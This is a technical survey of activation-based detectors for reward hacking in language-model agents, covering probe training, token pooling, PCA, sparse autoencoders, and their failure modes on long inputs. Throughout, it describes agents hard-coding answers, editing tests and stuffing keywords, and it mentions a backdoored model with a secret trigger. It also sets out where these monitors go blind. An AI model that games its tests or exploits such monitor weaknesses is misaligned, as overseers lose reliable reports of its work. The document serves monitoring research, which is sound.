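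Logistic regression can detect better than difference in means even when its direction is less stable. This is because it learns from every training activation and not just from the two class means, as *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) points out. In Bajwa and Poesio's tests on new datasets, logistic regression with mean pooling had the highest AUROC for deception (0.722) and high-stakes situations (0.774), while difference in means on the last token had the highest for sycophancy (0.879). *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026), a study of medical question answering, found little difference between the two methods except under one change of writing style, where difference in means was better by 0.070 on average.

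Difference in means is a good first choice with a few dozen examples and a useful check on more elaborate methods. Logistic regression is usually worth using once there are hundreds of varied examples. The whitened form corrects for noisy entries without training a classifier, but it needs either many examples or a sizeable λ.

### Pooling token scores

If $u_t$ is the probe's score for token *t* in a text of *T* tokens, the common pooling rules are:

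| Pooling | Score for the whole text |
|---|---|
| Mean | $\frac{1}{T}\sum_t u_t$ |
| Last token | $u_T$ |
| Maximum | the highest $u_t$ |
| Attention | $\sum_t a_t u_t$, with $a_t = e^{q^\top h_t} / \sum_s e^{q^\top h_s}$ |
| Top *k* | the mean of the *k* highest $u_t$ |

Attention pooling adds a second learned vector *q*, which determines each token's weight $a_t$. The weights are positive and add up to 1.

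Averaging the activations and then scoring the result gives the same score as scoring each token and then averaging the scores, but the order matters when taking the maximum. Some studies take the highest token score. Others take the highest value of each activation entry across tokens and then apply the probe, so the score can combine values from unrelated tokens.

Suppose an agent writes 200 tokens, 8 of which make up a hard-coded answer. The probe scores those 8 tokens +4 and the other 192 −1. Mean pooling gives (8 × 4 − 192)/200 = −0.8, and averaging only the top 8 scores gives +4. Both methods give −1 for an honest text whose 200 tokens all score −1, so the gap between the two texts is 0.2 with mean pooling and 5 with top-8 pooling. Last-token pooling misses the hack unless it comes at the end. With attention pooling, the result depends on the learned vector $q$. If $q^\top h_t$ is 3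 higher on the eight hack tokens than on the others, each of them gets about 20 times the weight of an ordinary token, and the text scores +1.3.

Real token scores are noisy, and the top-8 rule picks out the non-hacking tokens with the highest noise. The next table shows the average score for texts of different lengths, still with eight hacking tokens, after adding independent, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1 to every token's score. For attention pooling, the noise is assumed to be unrelated to the weights.

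| Tokens | Mean: honest / hacking | Attention: honest / hacking | Top 8: honest / hacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | −1.00 / −0.80 | −1.0 / +1.3 | +1.1 / +4.0 |
| 2,000 | −1.00 / −0.98 | −1.0 / −0.6 | +1.9 / +4.0 |
| 20,000 | −1.00 / −0.998 | −1.00 / −0.96 | +2.6 / +4.1 |

Longer honest texts get higher top-8 scores because they contain more tokens. A threshold of 2.5 that works well at 200 tokens would therefore flag most honest texts at 20,000. Mean pooling fails in the opposite way, because the eight tokens have less effect on the average as the text gets longer. Its AUROC in this example falls from 0.98 at 200 tokens to 0.58 at 20,000. Attention only delays this problem, because the small weights on thousands of ordinary tokens eventually add up to more than the large weights on the eight.

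One remedy is to average the scores over short windows and take the highest average. If the eight hacking tokens are next to each other, a ten-token window that contains them all scores +3. Averaging ten honest tokens cancels much of their noise, so even in 20,000 tokens the highest honest window would score no more than about +0.3. But if the hacking tokens are scattered, a window may contain only one of them and score −0.5, which is lower than some honest windows could score.

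### What happens on very long inputs

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) encountered all of these problems in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*. They built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, so their results concern harmful prompts, not reward hacking. They trained the probes and chose thresholds on separate sets of short prompts, then tested on prompts averaging more than 900,000 tokens, made by surrounding a request with the code of several software projects.

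| Probe | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 99.13% | 0.5% |
| Attention | 87.88% | 0.0% |
| Maximum, trained with the maximum | 0.4% | 7.76% |
| Maximum, trained with attention | 0.0% | 43.97% |
| Maximum, 20 heads | 0.0% | 82.14% |
| Attention within windows, highest window | 3.03% | 1.23% |
| Attention, trained on long prompts too | 1.34% | 1.17% |

The maximum probes here score each token with several heads, then add up each head's highest score. They caught nearly every attack but flagged between 8% and 82% of harmless prompts. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected for further tests uses attention within windows of ten tokens and takes the highest window score. It missed few attacks and flagged few harmless prompts, even without long training examples. Training an ordinary attention probe on long prompts worked about as well but cost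 22 times as much, because the activations no longer fitted in the accelerators' memory.

The choice of pooling also affected test error much more than the random starting point did. Kramár and colleagues trained each design from 100 random starting points and measured test error as a weighted average over all their datasets. Choosing the starting point that did best on validation data typically lowered this error by 0.003, while switching from the mean probe to the best design lowered it by 0.039.

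### HackTrace's comparison of pooling methods

Jiang and colleagues tested the top-*k* and window ideas from this work on reward hacking. Apart from the 88 fixed probes, every detector in the table below uses activations from layers 18 and 24 of Qwen3-8B at each token of the final turn. The scores are AUROCs computed within the same programming problem.

| Pooling | All test problems | Editable tests | Read-only tests |
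|---|---|---|---|
| 88 probes with fixed pooling, added together | 0.974 | 0.962 | 0.996 |
| Last token | 0.971 | 0.958 | 0.995 |
| Mean | 0.974 | 0.961 | 0.997 |
| Attention | 0.982 | 0.974 | 0.997 |
| Highest window of 32 tokens | 0.983 | 0.976 | 0.997 |
| Top 8 | 0.987 | 0.981 | 0.997 |

Top-8 pooling came first, and Jiang and colleagues had already chosen it by cross-validation on the training problems, before looking at the test results. But its lead is small. When they retrained with five random seeds, top-8 averaged 0.987 and attention averaged 0.985. They also estimate that errors in the labels they didn't have judged could account for differences of 0.002 to 0.006. The fixed probes would have beaten both, with 0.989, if cross-validation had selected 44 of them.

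The choice of pooling method made no practical difference with read-only tests, where the hacks are hard-coded or special-cased answers, because every method scored at least 0.995. It mattered somewhat with editable tests. The ranking changed on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which Jiang and colleagues tested only with editable tests. Attention scored 0.939, top-8 0.920 and the highest window 0.894. The ranking changes again on tasks unlike the training data, so top-8 isn't a safe default for every setting.

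HackTrace is also an easy test of pooling, because none of its turns is longer than 600 tokens. An agent that works for hours writes far more, and the table of noisy scores suggests that a top-8 threshold set on short turns would flag too much of its honest work. A developer could score each turn separately or set different thresholds for different lengths.

### Matching the pooling to the evidence

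Results on other behaviours suggest that the best pooling rule depends on where the evidence is in the text. In Bajwa and Poesio's sycophancy data, replies share a template and differ mainly in the final word, which either repeats the user's mistake or corrects it. Last-token probes did best on this data, and mean pooling did worst. Whether a conversation is high-stakes depends on the whole conversation, and the probes that used every token to detect this scored 0.737 to 0.774 on new data, compared with about 0.69 for last-token probes.

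*Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) found that last-token pooling worked best for recognising environmental topics in text, while max pooling worked best for social and governance topics. The paper suggests that max pooling helps when only a few tokens carry the signal, but is more sensitive to outliers.

Averaging over the tokens is the cautious choice for texts of moderate length when the evidence could be anywhere in them. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) tested probes that estimate how uncertain a model is, and averaging over the response held up best on new kinds of data. Using only the last token worked about as well on familiar data but was no more robust than using a token picked at random.

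Learned attention can also do worse than the plain mean. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) trained probes to reproduce a safety classifier's labels, and attention was consistently less accurate than the mean. The gap was particularly large on long responses in one dataset. Balancing the classes and adding regularisation narrowed that gap but did not close it.

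Evidence of reward hacking can be concentrated in one place or spread throughout a response. A hard-coded answer may occupy one line of a long program, which favours the maximum or the top *k*. The mean should work well for an essay padded with keywords throughout. A team that expects both could train two probes on the same activations and add their standardised scores, as Jiang and colleagues did. Their two learned detectors and the fixed probes together reached 0.990, compared with 0.987 for top-8 alone.

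### How many hacking examples a probe needs

There are usually many honest examples to train on but few confirmed hacks. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (Tyagi and Heimersheim, 2025) studies this imbalance on two tasks, neither of which is reward hacking: recognising spam emails from the activations of Gemma-2-9b, and recognising dishonest answers by Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. It compares training on equal numbers of positives and negatives with training on the same positives and every available negative (1,750 harmless emails or 340 honest answers).

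With 1 to 10 positive examples, the extra negatives raised the average AUROC of the five best probes by 0.045 on spam and 0.055 on honesty. With 50 to 150 positives, the gains were only 0.000 and 0.007. The benefit did not clearly carry over to a new dataset of spam text messages, where, with 1 to 10 positives, AUROC rose by 0.012 but recall at a 1% false positive rate fell by 0.031.

Tyagi and Heimersheim also had GPT-4o-mini write more spam emails based on the few real ones. Doubling the number of positive examples this way raised AUROC by 0.026 on average, about as much as doubling the number of real examples. Increasing it tenfold or twentyfold made the probes worse, especially when there were very few real emails to start from. Many of the generated emails resembled each other, and the probes probably began to learn GPT-4o-mini's style. Probes that compare an activation with the two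 class means worsened most, since many near-identical examples can shift a mean a lot.

Spam is an easy concept for a language model, and reward hacking takes many more forms, so a handful of examples is unlikely to work as well. In HackTrace, the fixed-pooling detector scored 0.941 after training on 294 attempts from the editable version and 0.983 after training on all 11,003. A few hundred confirmed hacks were therefore enough to train a fairly good probe, at least when nearly all were of one kind. The lower score with the smaller set may be partly due to less variety, because that set covered 52 programming problems and the full set covered 353.

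## Using principal component analysis

A team with only a few confirmed hacks may still have thousands of unlabelled generations. PCA can use all of them because it needs no labels, but the directions it finds may have nothing to do with reward hacking.

### The calculation

Suppose there are *n* generations, each pooled into one activation vector $x_i$. PCA first centres the data by subtracting the mean vector μ, then forms the covariance matrix, which records how each pair of entries varies together:

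$$C = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i-\mu)(x_i-\mu)^\top$$

The next step is to find the eigenvectors of *C*, the directions that the matrix stretches without turning:

$$C v_k = \lambda_k v_k, \qquad \lambda_1 \ge \lambda_2 \ge \dots$$

Each $v_k$ has length one, and $\lambda_k$ is the variance of the data along it. The first principal component, $v_1$, is therefore the direction of greatest variance. The second is the direction of greatest variance at right angles to the first, and so on. Dividing $\lambda_k$ by the sum of all the eigenvalues gives that component's share of the variance. Finally, each activation gets a score on each component by projection:

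$$s_{ik} = v_k^\top (x_i - \mu)$$

With *n* examples, at most *n* − 1 components have any variance. If there are 200 generations, 199 scores per generation are enough to describe the data fully, even if the original vectors have 4,096 entries.

### Plotting, compressing and detecting

Researchers use PCA for three purposes that are easy to confuse. The simplest is plotting each generation by its scores on the first two principal components and colouring it by label. Such a plot can suggest hypotheses, but it doesn't flag generations as reward hacking.

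PCA can also compress activations before they are passed to a classifier. The developer keeps the scores on, say, the first 50 components and trains logistic regression on those. Because the classifier learns from labels, it can ignore the first component and put its weight on the thirtieth. Wilhelm and colleagues compress SAE features in this way. However, the discarded components may contain the evidence of hacking.

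The most ambitious use of principal component analysis takes the first component as the detection direction, usually after subtracting one example in each pair from the other. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye et al., 2022) used this method to look for a direction that represents truth. *Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan et al., 2023) extended it to honesty, morality, power-seeking and other concepts, typically with 5 to 128 pairs.

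### High variance is not relevance

Suppose activations have two independent features. Feature 1, which might track prompt length, is unrelated to hacking and has a variance of 25. Feature 2 averages +1 for hacking and −1 for honest work, with a standard deviation of 0.5 within each class. If half the examples are hacks, the total variance of feature 2 is 1 + 0.25 = 1.25.

The first component is feature 1, which holds about 95% (25/26.25) of the variance but has an AUROC of 0.5. The second component holds the other 5% and has an AUROC of about 0.998. Someone who plotted both components would probably notice the two classes, but keeping only the first would discard all the information that separates them.

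Standardising each entry would remove the difference in variance here. It helps less with real activations, where an irrelevant property can affect hundreds of entries at once and still produce a large component. Burns and colleagues also point out that variance isn't intrinsic to what a network does. Stretching a direction in one layer and shrinking it again in the next can leave the network's behaviour unchanged, but it would change which component comes first.

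The problem is worse when hacks are rare. If a share *p* of the generations are hacks and the class means are a distance *d* apart, the difference between the classes contributes $p(1-p)d^2$ to the variance. In the example, this contribution is 1 when half the generations are hacks and only 0.04 when 1% are.

Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) encountered this in *Watch the Weights* with a backdoored model, which refuses harmful requests unless the prompt contains a secret trigger. They took activations at the first token of the model's reply to 313 harmful prompts and 313 similar harmless ones. When they added copies of the 313 harmful prompts with the trigger included, the first two components separated the triggered prompts from the rest. When they added only 10 triggered prompts instead, the separation disappeared. By the formula above, the trigger contributed about 14 times less to the variance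 in the second case.

This result makes it unlikely that a PCA plot of ordinary traffic would show hacks as a separate cluster. A fixed trigger should be easier to find than hacks that take many forms, and 10 prompts out of 636 is 1.6%, more than the 0.9% of HackTrace trajectories that contained a shortcut under the neutral prompt. However, the result comes from plots of a single model and concerns a backdoor, not reward hacking.

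### What paired differences fix

As with the difference in means, subtracting the activations of one answer in a pair from those of the other cancels most effects of their shared prompt. Suppose that 24.5 of feature 1's variance comes from the prompt and 0.5 from the answer. The difference between two answers to the same prompt then has a variance of 2 × 0.5 = 1 on feature 1. On feature 2, the differences average 2, with a variance of 2 × 0.25 = 0.5.

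There is a trap in the centring step. If every difference is hacking minus honest, centring subtracts the average difference, which is exactly the difference-in-means direction. PCA then finds only how the pairs differ from each other. Zou and colleagues avoid this by reversing every second difference, so that the average is close to zero. The matrix that PCA analyses is then approximately

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} d_i d_i^\top = \delta\delta^\top + S$$

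where $d_i$ is the difference for pair *i*, δ is the average of hacking minus honest, and *S* is the covariance of the differences around that average. The first component is close to δ if the first term outweighs the second.

*Controlling Thinking Speed in Reasoning Models* (2025) describes a similar procedure with 4,000 pairs of fast and slow reasoning, subtracting fast from slow in half the pairs and slow from fast in the other half. One variant in *EasySteer* (2025), a software framework, subtracts each pair's midpoint from both members, which has the same effect.

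The table applies these choices to the example. The middle columns show the variance that PCA finds along each feature.

| Data given to PCA | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | AUROC of first component |
|---|---|---|---|
| All activations | 25 | 1.25 | 0.5 |
| Differences in both orders | 1 | 4.5 | 0.998 |
| Differences in one order, centred | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Differences in both orders, answers less alike | 6 | 4.5 | 0.5 |

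In the last row, the answer contributes 3 to feature 1's variance instead of 0.5. Neither class scores higher on feature 1 on average, but two answers to the same prompt often differ on it by a lot, so feature 1 becomes the first component again. The difference in means would work much better, because these differences cancel out over many pairs. PCA can't cancel them because it doesn't use the information about which answer in each pair is the hack. A developer who knows this should usually start with the difference in means.

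PCA also does not determine the direction's sign, since $v$ and $-v$ are equally good solutions. A few labelled examples are enough to choose it. *Controlling Thinking Speed in Reasoning Models* sets the sign from the training pairs and then checks the direction on about 2,000 other pairs.

### What pairing leaves behind

Some irrelevant properties remain after the subtraction. *The Geometry of Concepts* (2024) found that, for differences between pairs of words in the first layer of Gemma-2-2B, the first component mainly tracked how much the words' last tokens differed in length. If hacking answers are consistently longer than honest ones, length will also affect the difference in means. Unlike the difference in means, PCA can pick up length even when neither class is consistently longer.

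Zou and colleagues report that their honesty direction distinguished instructed honesty from instructed dishonesty in held-out examples with over 90% accuracy. Their template puts the same statements after an instruction to pretend to be honest or dishonest, so the direction may partly detect the instruction. They also report that in separate question-answering tests, a small fraction of runs did much worse because the first component captured superficial features of the sampled examples.

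In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) gave Chinchilla-70B two versions of each movie review, one calling the review positive and the other calling it negative. The first principal component of the differences between the two versions' activations predicted the review's real sentiment well. The researchers then added either "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random, to the end of both versions. The first component's accuracy on sentiment fell to chance level, 50%, but it separated "Banana" pairs from "Shed" pairs well.

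*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) explains that a feature shared by both versions, such as a word, can leave a trace after subtraction because it can change how the model represents the part that differs. In coding data, the type of problem could have the same effect. Logistic regression trained with labels worked well in all of Farquhar and colleagues' experiments, so the information about sentiment was still in the activations.

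If no pairs are available, contrastive PCA is another way to remove irrelevant variance. It needs a target set that may contain hacks and a background set of known honest work, and takes the leading eigenvector of

$$C_{\text{target}} - \alpha\, C_{\text{background}}$$

In the example, the background has a variance of 25 on feature 1 and 0.25 on feature 2. With α = 1, subtraction leaves 0 and 1, so feature 2 comes first. *Network Comparison with Interpretable Contrastive Network Representation Learning* (2020) notes that setting α to zero gives ordinary PCA. With a very large α, the method only picks directions along which honest work hardly varies. *Contrastive Principal Component Analysis* (2017) found structure that ordinary PCA missed in images, sensor readings and biological data. It is unclear whether the method would find reward hacking, and hacks would still have to be common enough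 in the target set to affect the variance.

### When a few tokens dominate the variance

In real activations, the first component can hold even more of the variance than in the example. Delisle and Tan (2026) measured ten models in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* and found that the first component held 70% to 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers. The cause is massive activations, which are very large values in a few entries of the activation vector at a few tokens, often including the first token of a text. Early layers produce these values, and much of the attention from other tokens then goes to the tokens that have them.

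Delisle and Tan trained logistic probes on four tasks in eight of the models: two on sentiment, one on news topics and one on emotion. With full activations, the probes' average accuracy for each model was between 79% and 86%. Removing the first component changed this by less than 0.2 percentage points. Probes given only the first component scored 38% to 40%, which is close to guessing on tasks with two to six classes. The first component therefore carries very little information about what the text means, but the models do rely on it. Replacing it with its average in Qwen-2.5-7B raised the model's prediction loss from 2.6 to 8.4.

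None of these tasks involved reward hacking, but the result is a good reason not to use the first component of raw token activations as a detector. Excluding the first token sometimes fixes the problem. It reduced the first component's share from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B, but the share stayed at 99.7% in Qwen-2.5-7B.

Excluding tokens by the size of their activation vectors is more reliable. In the base version of Qwen3-8B, the model used for HackTrace, the first component held 99.1% of the variance at layer 18. Delisle and Tan then excluded activations more than five times the median size, which were 0.8% of the total, and the first component's share fell to 2.5%.

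### What massive activations mean for sparse autoencoders

The same component can make a sparse autoencoder (SAE) look better than it is. Researchers often judge an SAE by how much of the variance in the activations its reconstructions explain. Delisle and Tan's SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the variance, but the first component alone accounted for 99.888%. The SAEs missed 0.037% of the total variance, nearly all of it outside the first component. Since only 0.112% of the total lay outside that component, the SAEs missed about a third of the variance in the part of the activations that held the information the probes used.

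Massive activations also make some SAE features hard to reproduce. Delisle and Tan ranked features by how much removing each one increased the model's prediction loss, then looked for matches in SAEs trained from other random starting points. In GPT-2, about 47 of the top 50 features had no match, compared with about 27 of 50 features chosen at random. An SAE can rebuild the first principal component from many combinations of features, so each training run produces a different one.

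The remedy is to subtract the first component, train the SAE on what remains and add the component back to the reconstruction. In the affected models, this raised the share of top-50 features that recurred in another run from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. For an existing SAE, excluding from the ranking any features that partly align with the first component works about as well.

The effect on a detector may be small if its features are chosen using labels. When Delisle and Tan chose the 20 features most informative about each task's labels, average accuracy differed by less than one percentage point between the ordinary and corrected SAEs. It is riskier to choose features by their importance to the model, or to trust an SAE because it explains nearly all the variance.

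### When to use PCA, and when to distrust a plot

The first component makes most sense as a detection direction when a team has pairs of answers that differ in hacking but doesn't know which answer is the hack. The team then needs only a few labels to set the component's sign. PCA on labelled pairs can also help show whether different hacks share a direction. If keyword stuffing and test tampering change the activations in unrelated ways, no single component will account for most of the differences, and separate probes may work better than one.

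Compressing the activations is worth trying when there are many unlabelled generations and few labelled ones, because the components can be computed from all of them. Cross-validation can be used to choose how many components to keep, and a regularised probe on the full activations is the natural comparison. Keeping too few components can discard useful information. In nine models that Delisle and Tan tested, the 64 components after the first failed to explain 34% to 74% of the remaining variance.

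If the first axis of a PCA plot accounts for more than about 90% of the variance, a few extreme tokens are the likely cause. Colouring the points by length, prompt template or source model is a quick way to test other explanations for any clusters. If one of these separates the points as cleanly as the hacking label does, the clusters are poor evidence of a hacking direction.

Clusters can also depend on incidental wording in the prompt. Farquhar and colleagues plotted activations for true and false answers to questions based on common misconceptions. They saw no clusters for truth with their default prompt, but clusters began to appear when they added an instruction to interpret the questions literally. A plot without clusters is weak evidence too that the activations don't distinguish the classes, because a probe trained on labels may still find a direction that separates the classes almost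 perfectly but contributes little to the variance.

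## Using a sparse autoencoder, with one full pipeline worked through

PCA describes every activation with the same few directions, while a sparse autoencoder (SAE) has a much longer list, often tens of thousands of directions, and uses only a few of them for each activation. Ideally, one of these directions would represent something as specific as hard-coding a test's expected outputs, and its value would be zero whenever the model does anything else.

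### Encoder, decoder and sparsity rule

The encoder turns an activation *x* into a list of feature values *z*, and the decoder turns *z* back into an approximation of *x*. The standard version, which Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, use as their baseline, is

$$z = \text{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{pre}}$$

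ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each row of $W_{\text{enc}}$ works like a linear probe for one feature, and the matching column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction the feature adds to the reconstruction. The constant $b_{\text{pre}}$ centres the activations, and $b_{\text{enc}}$ sets how high a feature's score must be for it to become active.

Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

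The first term is the reconstruction loss. The second is the L1 penalty, which adds up the feature values and so favours descriptions that use few features.

Suppose an activation is (1.2, 1.6) and the SAE has three features, with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The first two features can rebuild the activation exactly with values of 1.2 and 1.6, which add up to 2.8. The third can do it alone with a value of 2, so using the third gives a lower penalty.

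The penalty also makes the value of every active feature slightly too small, so the reconstruction is missing a little of each one. This is called shrinkage. If the third feature has value *a*, the loss is $(2-a)^2 + \lambda a$, which is lowest at $a = 2 - \lambda/2$. With λ = 0.4, the feature's value is 1.8 instead of 2.

The top-*k* rule, which dates back to *k-Sparse Autoencoders* (2013), avoids shrinkage by dropping the penalty:

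$$z = \text{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}})\big), \qquad \mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2$$

A top-*k* SAE keeps the *k* largest values and sets the rest to zero. In the example, if the encoder's rows equal the three directions, the scores are 1.2, 1.6 and 2.0. With *k* = 1, only the third feature stays active, and it keeps its full value of 2.0. Gao and colleagues found that top-*k* SAEs reconstructed activations more accurately than ReLU SAEs with the same number of active features. Another common variant, JumpReLU, learns a separate threshold for each feature.

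A large dictionary can contain many dead features, meaning features that never activate. In tests by Gao and colleagues, up to 90% of features became dead during training without countermeasures. They initialized the encoder as the transpose of the decoder and added a loss term that trains dead features to reconstruct what the other features miss. With these changes, only 7% of features were dead in an SAE with 16 million features.

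### A detector from one feature

The simplest SAE detector reads a single feature. To find the best one, Gao and colleagues fit a one-variable logistic regression to every feature in turn and keep the feature with the lowest loss:

$$\min_{i,\,w,\,b}\; -\mathbb{E}\big[\,y \log \sigma(w z_i + b) + (1-y)\log\big(1 - \sigma(w z_i + b)\big)\big]$$

Here *y* is 1 for hacking and 0 for honest, σ is the function that turns a weighted sum into a probability, and $z_i$ is the feature's score before the sparsity rule. How the feature is selected may not matter much. *A is for Absorption* (2024) looked for features that indicate a word's first letter. Picking the feature most similar to an ordinary logistic probe gave nearly the same results as picking the one with the largest weight in an L1-penalised probe.

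One feature in GPT-4o shows some promise as a warning sign. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) compared GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning on bad advice or insecure code, which makes the model give malicious answers to unrelated questions. From their SAE's 2.1 million features, they took the 1,000 whose average activation had risen most, then added each feature's direction to the model's activations to see which ones caused malicious answers. The strongest effect came from a "toxic persona" feature, which is most active on quotes from morally questionable characters.

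The rise in this one feature's activation perfectly separated the misaligned models from the others. The feature was also more active in a version of GPT-4o trained on reward hacking than in a comparison model, even though the hacking version scored 0% on the misalignment test. But these results are averages over 44 prompts, none of which offered anything to hack. The feature may help to identify a model trained to hack, but these results don't show whether it can identify which of the model's answers are hacks.

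A feature can also correspond to one specific exploit. *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes agents that earned a reward of 0.02 for each message they sent during certain phases. One SAE feature tracked duplicate messages, which became more common late in training. A second tracked duplicate diary entries, which earned no reward. Counts from a simple text search confirmed both trends. A text search can therefore detect these behaviors once someone knows what to look for, and the features were mainly useful for working out what to search for.

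### A detector from several features

The second approach picks the *k* features whose means differ most between the classes. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, define the selected set as

$$d_i = \bar{z}_i^{+} - \bar{z}_i^{-}, \qquad \mathcal{I} = \{\, i : |d_i| \text{ is among the } k \text{ largest} \,\}$$

where $\bar{z}_i^{+}$ and $\bar{z}_i^{-}$ are the average values of feature *i* on the positive and negative training examples. They then train a logistic regression with an L1 penalty on those features. They used *k* = 16 for probes that people could interpret and *k* = 128 for accuracy. Across 113 classification tasks, none of them about reward hacking, larger values of *k* worked better on average.

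This formula favours features that have large values everywhere. Suppose one feature averages 10.0 on hacks and 9.5 on honest work, with a standard deviation of 4 within each class. Another averages 0.3 on hacks and 0 on honest work, with a standard deviation of 0.2 within each class. The first has the larger difference in means, 0.5 against 0.3, but that is only 0.125 standard deviations, compared with 1.5 for the second. It therefore usually makes sense to divide the difference by the standard deviation before ranking.

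Searching through thousands of features also turns up some that differ between the classes by luck. With 50 examples per class and 8,000 independent, normally distributed features unrelated to hacking, the largest difference would typically be about 0.8 standard deviations. That feature's AUROC would be about 0.71 on the training examples and 0.5 on new ones. Selected features therefore have to be scored on examples that weren't used to select them.

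Kantamneni and colleagues trained probes to recognise sentences containing the phrase "living room". One of the top eight features responded to mentions of living rooms, but another, which shouldn't have been selected, responded to objects and materials used in scientific experiments. They had a language model rank the eight features by relevance, using written descriptions. On sentences in other languages, a probe that used only the top-ranked feature had an AUROC 0.024 higher than one that used all eight.

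Such descriptions can be wrong too. Gao and colleagues mention a feature that is active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". If it were described as responding to every "stop", the description would still score highly on a common automatic check, which mostly tests whether the description covers the cases where the feature is active. A feature described as "cheating on tests" might respond only to the word "cheat" in a discussion of exams.

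The third approach gives a classifier all the features and uses an L1 penalty to set most of the weights to zero. Bricken, Marcus and colleagues, in *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*, did this for prompts about biological weapons, in work they describe as preliminary. Pooling by taking each feature's maximum over the prompt gave the classifier about 100 times as many active features as reading only the last token. It worked better than the last token on prompts written by a language model but worse on prompts written by people. The researchers suspect the extra features made it easier to overfit to the synthetic training prompts.

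### Where an SAE can lose information

A detector that takes only *z* as input can't use anything the encoder leaves out. Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations at one layer with reconstructions from their largest SAE. The model's predictions became as poor as those of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute, although the SAE scored 98.2% on a standard measure of fidelity. A faint sign of hacking is particularly easy to lose, because a top-64 rule sets a feature to zero at any token where it ranks 65th or lower.

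The residual, which is the difference between the true activation and its reconstruction, can carry a lot of information. Bricken and colleagues trained a classifier on it that performed about as well as classifiers trained on the features or on the raw activations. They suggest shrinkage as a possible reason, since it leaves a small remnant of every active feature in the residual, like the missing 0.2 in the example above. When the feature classifier did worse than the one trained on raw activations, adding the residual classifier's prediction as an extra input closed the gap.

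Another remedy is to change what the SAE is trained to preserve. *IR$^3$* (2026), which uses an SAE to break down a reward model's scores, adds a loss term for errors along the direction that determines the score. A developer could do the same with the direction of a hacking probe, but would then need labels to train the SAE.

The SAE can also spread information about hacking over several features. Suppose 40% of hacks are edited tests, 35% are hard-coded outputs and 25% are keyword stuffing, and the SAE has a perfect feature for each. The best single feature catches 40% of the hacks, but its AUROC is only 0.70 because the other 60% score zero, the same as honest work. Adding the three features together would give an AUROC of 1. Larger dictionaries tend to split behaviours more finely, so they can make a one-feature detector worse.

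Absorption is a related problem that is harder to notice. In absorption, a general feature stays inactive on some cases because a more specific feature already covers them. For example, a feature for edited tests might be zero when the agent deletes the whole test file, because a feature for file deletion is active instead. Someone who checked the general feature on only a few typical hacks would see it working and miss the gap.

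The text used to train the SAE also matters. An SAE learns features that help it rebuild its training activations, so one trained on ordinary web text, which has few examples of agents overwriting their own test files, may not learn features for that behavior. Bricken and colleagues got better classifiers on all their datasets except the human-written one when they included extra biology text in the SAE's training data. They also needed to include the markers for human and assistant turns in the training text for both the SAE and the classifier if the language model had been trained with those markers.

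Training an SAE on the relevant data has its own risks. In *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound*, Nagilla, Manta and colleagues (2026) trained one on high-reward and low-reward reasoning by models in reinforcement learning. They measured separation with the silhouette score, which is near 0 when two groups overlap and near 1 when they form tight, distant clusters. All 16,384 features together scored 0.005. The features that individually separated the groups scored 0.79 after they were compressed for plotting. In a general-purpose SAE for the same model, Llama-3.1-8B, the 50 features that differed most between the groups scored only 0.02.

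The 0.79 is weaker evidence for training on one's own data than it looks, because Nagilla and colleagues selected and scored the features on the same examples. They attribute the result largely to fitting that dataset. Much of the difference between the classes was also in the form of the answers. A classifier that used only length, whether the reasoning section was closed and whether there was a boxed final answer had an AUROC of 0.70.

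### The pipeline of Wilhelm and colleagues

Wilhelm and colleagues built a reward hacking detector that uses all the SAE features, compressed with PCA. They tested it on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Llama 3.1-8B and Falcon3-7B.

Each model had six adapters. The control adapter was trained on Stanford Alpaca, a set of general instructions, and the hack adapter on School of Reward Hacks. The other four were trained on mixtures of the two, with 5%, 10%, 50% or 90% School of Reward Hacks data. The detector was built using activations from only the control and hack adapters, so the four mixed adapters test it on adapters that weren't used to build it. Training the SAEs, training the classifiers and testing each used a separate part of the data.

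The researchers then recorded the residual stream at every token in the last four layers and trained an SAE with 8,000 features for each layer. They trained the SAEs on activations from both adapters, which avoids the problem of unrelated text. But 8,000 features is a small dictionary, about twice the 4,096 entries in Llama 3.1-8B's activation vector. The size comes from *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), which studied a one-layer transformer. A small dictionary is likely to have broad features, and may have none for a particular kind of hack.

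The SAEs were probably also trained on little data. Wang and colleagues trained theirs on 136 billion tokens, while School of Reward Hacks has only 1,073 tasks. According to *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), SAEs can do well on functional measures with much less data than usual, but the individual features keep becoming more reproducible as the data grows. Reproducibility matters less here than it would for a one-feature detector, because this pipeline mixes all the features together.

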